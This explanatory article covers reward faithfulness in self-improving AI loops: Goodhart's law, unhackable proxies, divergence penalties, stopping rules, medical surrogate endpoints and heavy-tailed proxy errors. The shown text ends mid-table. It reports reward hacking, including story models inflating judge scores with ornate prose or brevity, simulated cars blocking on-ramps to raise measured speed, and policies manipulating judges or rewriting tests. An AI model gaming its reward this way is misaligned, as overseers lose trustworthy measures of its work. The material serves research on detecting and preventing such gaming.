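# Reward faithfulness in self-improving loops: when optimizing a proxy still serves a subjective target

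## The loop, the proxy and the target

A self-improving loop repeatedly proposes changes to a system, scores them and builds on the ones that score best, with the system itself doing part of the work. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a language model or a program built around one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires such a loop to be autonomous, meaning that no person labels or corrects outputs while it runs, and continuous, meaning that each round starts from the results of the previous one. Other models may still take part as teachers or graders.

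A loop's results depend heavily on its score. A programmer can run a test to see whether code passes. No such test exists for good fiction or sound advice, so the designer picks something measurable and has the loop raise that instead. The target is what the designer wants more of, and the proxy is the measurable stand-in. An optimization run is faithful when gains on the proxy come with gains on the target over the range the run covers. "Reward faithfulness" is not an established term in this sense. The literature mostly discusses its opposite, gaming or reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in ways that leave the target unchanged or make it worse.

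### One round of a story-writing loop

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write long stories. In each round, the model writes five drafts from one prompt. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores each draft, adding points for six qualities (such as narrative arc and voice), subtracting points for ten faults (such as over-explanation and predictability), and applying a small open-ended bonus and penalty. Software adjusts the scores for repetition, wrong length and empty output, then compares each draft's score with the average of the five. A training step then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make text like the above-average drafts more likely and text like the below-average drafts less likely. The 160 training steps took about 48 hours and cost just under $500. Each group of drafts also included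 one human-written story as a high-scoring example, though a run without it did nearly as well.

The score rose from 18.5 for the starting model to 52.1, with a different model, GPT-5.4, doing the final grading. Along the way, the score went up in two cases for reasons that few readers would call better writing. Models trained toward the positive qualities began to write purple prose, so the researchers added "overwrought language" to the list of faults. Very short stories also earned inflated scores because the judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults, so the researchers scaled the reward by length.

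The policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. For a language model, this is its probability distribution over responses. A judge is a language model that scores outputs by following instructions written in ordinary prose. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which also trains a story writer, gives its judge a writing prompt and two stories and asks which is better for "fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension, and narrative substance". The instructions include a warning not to prefer a story merely for being shorter, presumably because judges had done so.

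A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for the judge to apply. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A story that meets criteria with weights 5 and 3 and misses one with weight 2 scores 0.8. A judge that checks listed criteria one by one is often called a verifier.

A reward model does a similar job differently. It learns from pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one, and it returns a single number that predicts which output people would prefer. Rajendhran and colleagues chose a judge over a reward model partly because a single number doesn't show which quality has changed, and partly because a reward model can become less accurate as the policy drifts away from the examples the reward model learned from.

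### What varies between loops

The story-writing loop changes the model's weights. Other loops keep the weights fixed and rewrite the prompt or the code around the model. Yang and colleagues also include methods that refine an output as the model produces it, without making any lasting changes.

The scorer also varies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI judges, programs such as unit tests or mathematics checkers, and reward models that learn from people, and argues that each discards something. A reward model reduces many people's preferences to one number, while an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

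People wrote the story rubric and amended it when the prose became too ornate. Yang and colleagues want the loop to take over evaluation too. They argue that fixed benchmarks go out of date and human evaluation does not scale. But the tests would then change along with the system they measure.

Loops also differ in how strongly they optimize the score. The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the scorer rewards. *StoryAlign* (2026) compares reward models for fiction this way, having each one pick the best of 16 stories.

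Researchers often measure how far such a search has moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

Here π is the new policy, π_init is the initial policy, and y is an output drawn from the new policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula in its experiments. Keeping the best of 16 outputs gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the chosen output is about six times as likely under the new policy as under the initial one, averaged by geometric mean. The best of 1,000 gives about 6 nats and the best of 60,000 about 10, so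 generating sixty times as many outputs adds only about four nats.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training in the story example, can move the policy much further from its start, since each step begins from the policy the previous step produced. Many training recipes therefore lower the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence to keep the policy near its start. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for comparable gains, and they advise against using KL to compare optimization methods.

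### Estimating a subjective target

A target is subjective when its final standard is people's considered judgment rather than a checkable fact. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that a reward for fiction is hard to design because there are no ground-truth answers. Researchers can still measure readers' judgments by showing them two texts, hiding where each came from, and asking which is better.

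Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Writers who had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree or were studying for one wrote the human excerpts, and prompted AI models generated the others. The readers were 28 people with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public. On writing quality, the trained readers strongly favoured the human text, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (1 means no preference, and lower values favour the human text). The general readers favoured the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

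A target of "good prose" is therefore incomplete until the designer says whose judgment counts. A loop that learned from the general readers in that comparison would have moved toward text that the trained readers rejected. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar split across earlier studies, in which average readers tended to rank AI text above human text and literary experts tended to do the reverse. The human writers also differed between those studies, so differences between the readers may not explain the whole split.

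Both groups' verdicts changed after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors. Both then preferred the AI text for quality, with odds ratios of 1.87 among trained readers and 5.42 among general readers. The models dated from 2024, so the study is a poor guide to how well current systems write, but its design is still useful and its results show why sample size matters. When judging the prompted text, general readers agreed with one another at only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One general reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's, yet 516 of them together showed a clear preference.

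### Why a gold measure is still a proxy

No research group can pay hundreds of readers to judge every draft in every training step, so researchers usually check the proxy against a gold measure, a better but more expensive estimate of the target that is not used in the optimization. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* grades the same responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It records the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. The paper states that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

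*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the training verifier against a panel of three frontier models, counting only their unanimous verdict on each criterion. Individual panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a standard accuracy measure (macro-F1, out of 100) against human graders in medicine and science, roughly as well as human graders match each other. Because the panel and the verifier apply the same rubric, any gap between their scores must come from the verifier. But if the rubric omits something readers care about, neither score measures it, and the gap stays at zero while the writing gets worse.

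A gold measure can also be accurate on one kind of comparison and nearly useless on another. *StoryAlign* tested a widely used method of scoring stories and found it was right on 94% of pairs where language models wrote both stories, but on only 54% of pairs with one human and one machine story, little better than chance. Anyone who had validated the method only on machine-written pairs would have overestimated its accuracy on mixed pairs.

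Even human labels are an imperfect measure of the target. Gao and colleagues, who used a reward model as their gold measure, point out that people sometimes pick an output that only appears to match what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The trouble with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the number people try to hit, called the proxy here.) Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law in *Categorizing Variants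 of Goodhart's Law*.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors. The top-scoring draft of sixteen is probably both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, when height is only imperfectly correlated with ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect is also mild. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of a draft's lead in score reflects better quality, and a higher score still means higher expected quality.

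Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may give wrong readings in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Gao and colleagues describe an equivalent for language models, in which a reward model learns from examples where longer answers are always better, then keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The purple prose in the story-writing loop looks like a case of this, since vivid language improves most flat drafts up to a point.

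In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the proxy in a way that bypasses the reason it correlates with the target. A teacher who raises the grades in the register raises the measure of learning without teaching anyone anything. Answer length can fail as a proxy in this way too. Even if informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. An overlong answer can therefore have either of two causes, and its length alone is not enough to tell which.

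Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The stock example, which may be legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In a self-improving loop, the agent would be the policy, manipulating whatever scores it. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this. That reassurance no longer holds, because the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists manipulating judges and rewriting tests among its typical patterns of reward hacking.

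### Three outcomes

When a loop raises its proxy, the target may rise, stall or fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls it a weak Goodhart's law when the target stalls, because further optimization is useless, and a strong one when the target falls, because further optimization does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case in which the target still rises. Differences in score among the very highest scorers stop tracking differences in quality, but average quality keeps increasing as the score threshold rises. A run can therefore remain faithful even if its proxy overstates every gain and can no longer rank the best candidates.

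These cases are defined in the limit of ever stronger optimization. A real run stops at some point, and it can pass through all three outcomes in turn as the target rises, levels off and then declines. Whether the run was faithful therefore depends on where it stopped as well as on the proxy.

The literature uses these terms more loosely than this division suggests. *Rubric Dropout* defines reward hacking as a high reward from the training judge and a large gap between the proxy and gold scores on unfamiliar test prompts. By that definition, a run may count as hacked even if its gold score rose.

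In the story-writing loop, two annotators, reading blind, preferred the trained model to its starting point in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, with a 95% interval from 55 to 80%. For those two readers, the target rose over the run as a whole. But they also complained of heavy, jargon-filled, strained prose, even though the rubric already penalized overwrought language. Some of the rise in score may well have come from gaming the rubric, even if the run was faithful on balance. The annotators compared only the finished model with the original, so it is unclear whether the last training steps were still improving the stories or had begun to make them worse.

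## Conditions for a proxy to be safe to optimize

Whether a run stays faithful depends partly on where it stops, so a designer wants to know in advance how far to trust the proxy. The strictest condition for trusting it covers every policy change the system could make. Weaker conditions cover only the changes a run actually makes, or only the behaviour of its starting policy. They are easier to meet and check, but they guarantee less.

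### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, which is their name for the target. Write J_P(π) and J_T(π) for the proxy and target values that a policy π earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_P(\pi) < J_P(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi')$$

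and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score even if one of them is better.

Their example is a robot that cleans any of three rooms for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, even though it omits a third of what the owner wants. (A writing rubric that omits part of quality might be hackable or unhackable.) Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. Counting all rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if the values are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the proxy scores cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third, which is worth more than both together.

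These results depend on the robot making a fixed choice about each room. Suppose it can also act at random, and the proxy again ignores the kitchen. Policy A cleans only the attic, every day, and earns 1 on both the proxy and the target. Policy B cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, and earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the target. Switching from B to A raises the proxy and lowers the target, so the proxy that was safe for the eight fixed policies is now hackable.

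The same thing happens in general because a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, so it is linear in these frequencies. If two linear functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in these frequencies raises one function and lowers the other. A policy that can shift its probabilities slightly in any direction can make that change. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones, which are useless, and ones that rank every policy exactly as the target does.

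Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Excluding policies with low proxy scores, which a competent optimizer will not settle on, or policies that act very randomly does not change the result, because either exclusion leaves a region in which small adjustments in every direction are possible. If the policies are limited to a finite list and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target. The proof gradually changes the target's weights toward a reward that would reverse the order of some pair of policies. Any pair must tie before its order reverses, so stopping at the first new tie gives a proxy that scores two policies equally without reversing any pair.

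A loop that trains a model's weights adjusts probabilities continuously, so it resembles the case in which unhackability fails. If the loop instead keeps the weights fixed and chooses among twenty prompts, it searches a finite list, for which some unhackable proxy exists. But to confirm that a particular score is unhackable, readers would have to compare the outputs of all 190 pairs of prompts. The designer could then skip the score and use the prompt that readers liked best.

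For a subjective target, then, nobody can confirm unhackability in any case where the proxy is needed. Refuting it takes only one pair of policies that readers and the score clearly rank in opposite orders. But a refutation is little help in predicting a real run, because the definition counts any reversed pair, including pairs that no optimizer would ever move between. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. The robot is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, but a policy that does so would have enormous true value and a low dishwashing score, and the dishwashing reward is hackable because such a policy exists. They call their definition arguably too strict and suggest that future work weight reversals by how likely they are to come up in training.

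### Agreement along the path

A run visits only a narrow path through the possible policies, and it is enough for the proxy and target to agree there. The gradient of a function, written ∇, points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. A small step v changes the target by about ∇T · v, where the dot is the dot product. An optimizer that climbs the proxy steps along ∇P, so the target rises as long as

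$$\nabla P \cdot \nabla T > 0$$

or, equivalently, as long as the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. If this holds at every point on the path and the steps are small, the target never falls.

Suppose a story has an amount of substance a and an amount of ornament b. The proxy rewards both without limit, while readers tire of ornament:

$$P = a + b, \qquad T = a + b - \tfrac{b^2}{4}$$

The proxy's gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so an optimizer that starts at zero raises a and b equally, giving a = b = t. Along that path, P = 2t and T = 2t − t²/4. The target's gradient is (1, 1 − b/2), so its dot product with the proxy's gradient is 2 − t/2.

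| t | Proxy P | Target T | Dot product of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | −1 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | −2 |

The target peaks at t = 4 and returns to zero at t = 8, while the proxy keeps rising. The two gradients are identical at the start, so a designer who compared proxy and target on the first few drafts would find no fault in the proxy. Ornament starts to do harm at t = 2, but the gains in substance outweigh the damage until t = 4. The run is still faithful during that stretch, even though part of each rise in score comes from gaming.

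Whether a proxy is safe to optimize also depends on the search method. An optimizer that added substance without ornament would keep b at zero, so P and T would stay equal however far it optimized.

Nobody can compute ∇T for a subjective target, because readers' judgments do not come with a formula to differentiate. Readers can instead compare successive saved versions of a model, which shows whether the target rose or fell between them. Neighbouring versions differ little, so this takes many comparisons. If readers prefer the newer version 55% of the time, it takes roughly 780 independent comparisons to distinguish that from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Comparing versions that are further apart takes fewer comparisons but locates the peak less precisely. Either way, the comparison detects a fall only after it has happened, so the designer has to keep the earlier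 versions and be willing to go back to one.

### Limits on the policy and a rule for stopping

In the story example, the target falls because its formula curves downward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same rise and fall can occur when proxy and target are both linear, because of limits on what the policy can do.

A policy can be described by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward can be represented as an arrow pointing in the direction that increases the reward fastest, after removing any component that doesn't affect how policies rank. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the target's arrow measures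 how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves straight along the proxy's arrow. If the angle between that arrow and the target's is below 90 degrees, the target rises too. Eventually the optimizer reaches a face and has to slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the target's arrow, in which case the target begins to fall.

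In a two-dimensional example, let x be substance, which cannot exceed 1, and let y be ornament, which cannot exceed 2. The proxy is 2x + y and the target is 2x − y, so their gradients are about 53 degrees apart. Starting from zero, the optimizer moves along (2, 1) until substance reaches its limit at x = 1, y = 0.5, where the proxy is 2.5 and the target is 1.5. After that, it can raise the proxy only by adding ornament, which it does until y = 2, where the proxy is 4 and the target is back at 0. The proxy and target disagree about ornament throughout, but this does little damage while the optimizer can still add substance.

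Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between proxy and target is at most θ. The rule is to stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_P(\pi_{i+1}) - J_P(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \, \lVert R_P \rVert$$

where η is the occupancy measure and ‖R_P‖ is the length of the proxy's arrow. The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, that gain is ‖R_P‖ cos φ. The target's arrow is then at most φ + θ away from the step, so the target is certain to rise if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ being greater than sin θ. In the two-dimensional case, the threshold is about 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and only 1 along the limit, so the rule stops the run exactly where the target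 peaks.

The rule can stop too early because it is designed for the worst target that the angle allows. Suppose readers had liked ornament and the target was x + 2y, about 37 degrees from the proxy. The rule would still stop at the same point, with the target at 2, although continuing would have raised it to 5. A designer who knows only that the angle is at most 53 degrees cannot tell this case from the original one.

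Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. Without the rule, the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With it, the target never fell, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The 19.3% depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. They also knew the true angle in every experiment. A designer who doesn't know it and sets θ too low loses the guarantee and may do as badly as without the rule.

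They suggest that expert judgment could supply an estimate of the angle. That seems optimistic for a subjective target, because readers can rate only texts that exist, while the angle depends on every text the model could write, including the strange ones that heavy optimization might produce. The angle also depends on which readers are judging. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of imitated authors, trained and general readers favoured opposite texts, so a proxy could be at a small angle to one group's judgment and at more than 90 degrees to the other's. Nobody could therefore establish the bound that the rule needs. A designer can still use the geometry by trusting further gains less when the policy is changing a great deal for each extra point of score.

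### Correlation under the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking something that tracks the goal there. They set a much weaker condition, which is that the proxy and the target have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy (their term for the starting policy) visits. The two may differ by any amount elsewhere.

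Requiring a positive correlation r is close to requiring the gradient condition only at the starting point. Suppose the first training step changes each output's probability by a percentage proportional to how far its proxy score is above or below average. The average target value then changes in proportion to the covariance of proxy and target under the starting policy, which is positive exactly when r is positive. A positive correlation therefore implies that the first step improves the target, but it doesn't guarantee that later steps will.

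In one example, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers in a traffic simulator. The target is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers optimized average speed alone, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The target, measured as negative commute time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

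Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking has occurred when the optimized policy does worse on the target than the base policy. This threshold is lenient. In the story example, hacking would begin only after t = 8, although every step after t = 4 did harm.

To prevent hacking, they penalize the distance between the new policy and the base policy, measured by the chi-squared divergence. For a language model that gives one response y to a prompt, this is

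$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

With σ_P and σ_T for the standard deviations of proxy and target under the base policy, they prove that

$$\frac{J_T(\pi) - J_T(\pi_{\text{init}})}{\sigma_T} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi_{\text{init}})}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

as long as the new policy produces nothing that was impossible under the old one. The reasoning is short. Under the base policy, one can split the proxy into a part that follows the target and an error that is uncorrelated with it. Moving the policy a given distance can raise the average error only so much, and the square-root term is the most it can contribute. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must reflect a gain on the target.

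The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, and √(1 − r²) is its sine. The bound is therefore positive only when the proxy's gain per unit of distance exceeds that sine. Karwowski and colleagues use the same test to decide when to stop, but they measure distance differently.

Stronger selection quickly makes the test harder to pass. If scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, keeping the better of two outputs is guaranteed to raise the target when the correlation r is above about 0.21. The threshold rises to about 0.76 for the best of 16 and about 0.93 for the best of 100. Below these thresholds, the target may well still rise, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

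In training, the method subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy, and the multiple shrinks as r grows. For text that the starting model almost never wrote, the more usual KL penalty grows slowly, while chi-squared grows exponentially in the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the target and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37 on the target. Optimizing the proxy with no penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used, and the gap of 0.13 between them is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The experiment involved no human readers, and the researchers found that enough optimization could also hack the large reward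 model, so it was a limited stand-in for a real target.

The choice of what to penalize matters more when a system takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision stays close to the base policy on every choice, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in individual choices failed to improve on the base policy in this simulation. Penalizing differences in the states the policy reached and the actions it took in them cut the base policy's shortfall by about a third. The two penalties are the same for a model that writes one response to a prompt, but they differ for an agent that works over many turns.

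The designer can measure the correlation r even when the target is subjective, by sampling outputs from the starting model and having readers rate them without seeing the proxy's scores. Each output needs ratings from many readers, because disagreement between individuals pulls the measured correlation toward zero. The result applies only to outputs like those sampled, as the mixed pairs in *StoryAlign* showed. In a self-improving loop, each round starts from the previous round's winner, so the original r applies less and less to the current model. To preserve the guarantee, the designer has to keep measuring distance from the original policy, or collect new ratings whenever the starting point moves.

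### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long used proxies. Trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, which appears sooner and tends to correlate well with the outcome they care about.

The best-known failure involved heart drugs. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles and are associated with cardiac death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs saved lives. It randomly assigned patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress to an active drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were meant to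 prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo.

In this trial, the drugs suppressed the beats without anyone gaming the measure, and the beats were associated with a higher risk of death. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) discusses this pattern, known as the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

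The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure that gives a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. In practice, this mostly means that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds no information about the outcome. The extra beats did not meet this standard in CAST. The drugs suppressed them, which should have meant fewer deaths, yet more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, so the beats did not capture the drugs' whole effect.

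Prentice's criterion is hard to apply. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that his working criteria are not straightforward to verify and match his definition only when the endpoints are binary. Meeting them also does not establish a causal link. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria do not account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For a writing loop, the criterion would require that, given a story's score, whether the story was written before or after training provides no further information about its quality. Testing this requires readers' verdicts on the trained model's stories, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

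VanderWeele's own approach is to ask how the paradox could arise in a particular case. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes it as three questions, and each has a counterpart in a writing loop:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Training could make every story sound alike, which a judge that reads one story at a time would miss.
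- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because something else causes both? Story length could be such a surrogate, if skilled writers simply tend to write more.
- Might the treatment move the surrogate in different cases from the ones where the surrogate affects the outcome?

The last possibility can make a proxy fail even when raising the score improves outcomes on average. Suppose that for 80 of 100 prompts the score doesn't affect quality, and for the other 20 each added point of score adds a point of quality. Training raises the score by 10 points on the 80 and lowers it by 5 on the 20. The average score then rises by 7 points, but the average quality of the stories falls by 1. A designer who looks only at averages would miss this, but might catch it by breaking the results down by type of prompt.

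The retinal paper describes answering these questions as a subjective assessment, which can only raise or lower confidence in a surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test on observed data. For a subjective target, those data would have to include readers' judgments. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that the standard tests of a surrogate do not fully rule out the paradox.

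A designer with records of many finished runs could check whether the runs that raised the score most also produced the stories readers liked most. This would be better evidence than a correlation across individual stories because it concerns the effect of optimizing the score, but it would apply only to similar optimization methods. A score that tracked readers' judgments when a system picked the best of 16 drafts might not do so under reinforcement learning, just as a surrogate endpoint that works for one drug may fail for another.

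## How errors in the proxy grow with stronger selection

A score can be accurate on ordinary drafts and wrong about the few that score highest, and those few are the ones a loop keeps. A simple model of the problem treats the proxy P as the target T plus an error X,

$$P = T + X$$

and asks what happens to the average of T when the loop keeps only outputs with a high P. The answer depends on how often large errors occur, and on whether they fall mostly on good outputs or on bad ones.

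### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages. The expected target for an output with score p is then

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With equal variances, a draft that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. The split is even because, on a bell curve, two fairly unusual values are much more likely than one extreme value. If the error has three times the variance of quality, a draft that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 1, but stricter selection still raises expected quality.

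With both variances equal to 1, selection has these effects:

| Drafts kept | Average score | Average quality | Correlation of score and quality among the drafts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

A designer who checked this score only on the top 0.1% of drafts would think it nearly useless, even though selecting by it had raised quality by more than two standard deviations.

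Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the formula to errors that depend on quality. If the two are jointly normal with covariance c, the multiplier on p becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2c}$$

The multiplier can be negative. If quality has variance 1, error has variance 4 and c is −1.5, each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less quality. The multiplier has the same sign as the correlation between proxy and target, and it is always positive when quality varies more than error. With bell curves, a positive correlation therefore guarantees that every step of optimization helps, as long as the curves hold far beyond any output the designer has sampled.

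### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. When the proxy's error has a heavy tail, a very high score usually comes from an extreme error rather than from a moderate error combined with moderately high quality.

To reach a score of 10, a draft of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9, while a draft of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10. The table shows how many times more likely the better draft is to reach each score. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

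| Score needed | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 300 million | 2.7 | 1.17 |

When errors are normally distributed, a higher target value gives a candidate a growing advantage as the selection threshold rises, but when errors are exponential, that advantage stays constant and the average target stops improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the exponential case for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error averages 1, selection raises the average target from 0.5 to about 0.58, and stricter selection raises it no further.

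When errors follow a power law, even a very accurate proxy can stop helping under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example in which the error has only 1/256 of the target's standard deviation, so proxy and target start out almost perfectly correlated. As selection tightens, the average target value rises, then drops sharply back to its level without selection.

When stronger selection starts to lower quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the selected drafts. With the power-law error in the table, errors above a given threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. A draft of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to score at least 10, so among such drafts that reach this score, the average error and average score are both 15. A draft of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, so its error averages 13.5 and its score averages 14.5, which is lower than the average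 for the worse drafts.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang infer from such cases that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping only roughly the top half, and keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Choosing the best of 16 drafts would require about 0.998, compared with 0.76 under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for normally distributed scores. The rule describes a bad case, in which the error follows a power law and the target has a ceiling. When the target also had a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that stronger selection began to lower the target only at about one candidate in four million.

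*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the proxy score required for selection rises, the average target value among selected outputs returns to its level without selection. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than every exponential, and the target has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

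### Four classes of outcome

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort these outcomes into four classes by what happens in the limit of ever stricter selection.

| Class | Average target | Correlation among top scorers | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive | Heavy-tailed target, light-tailed error, independent |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero | Normal target and error, with the target varying more if they are dependent |
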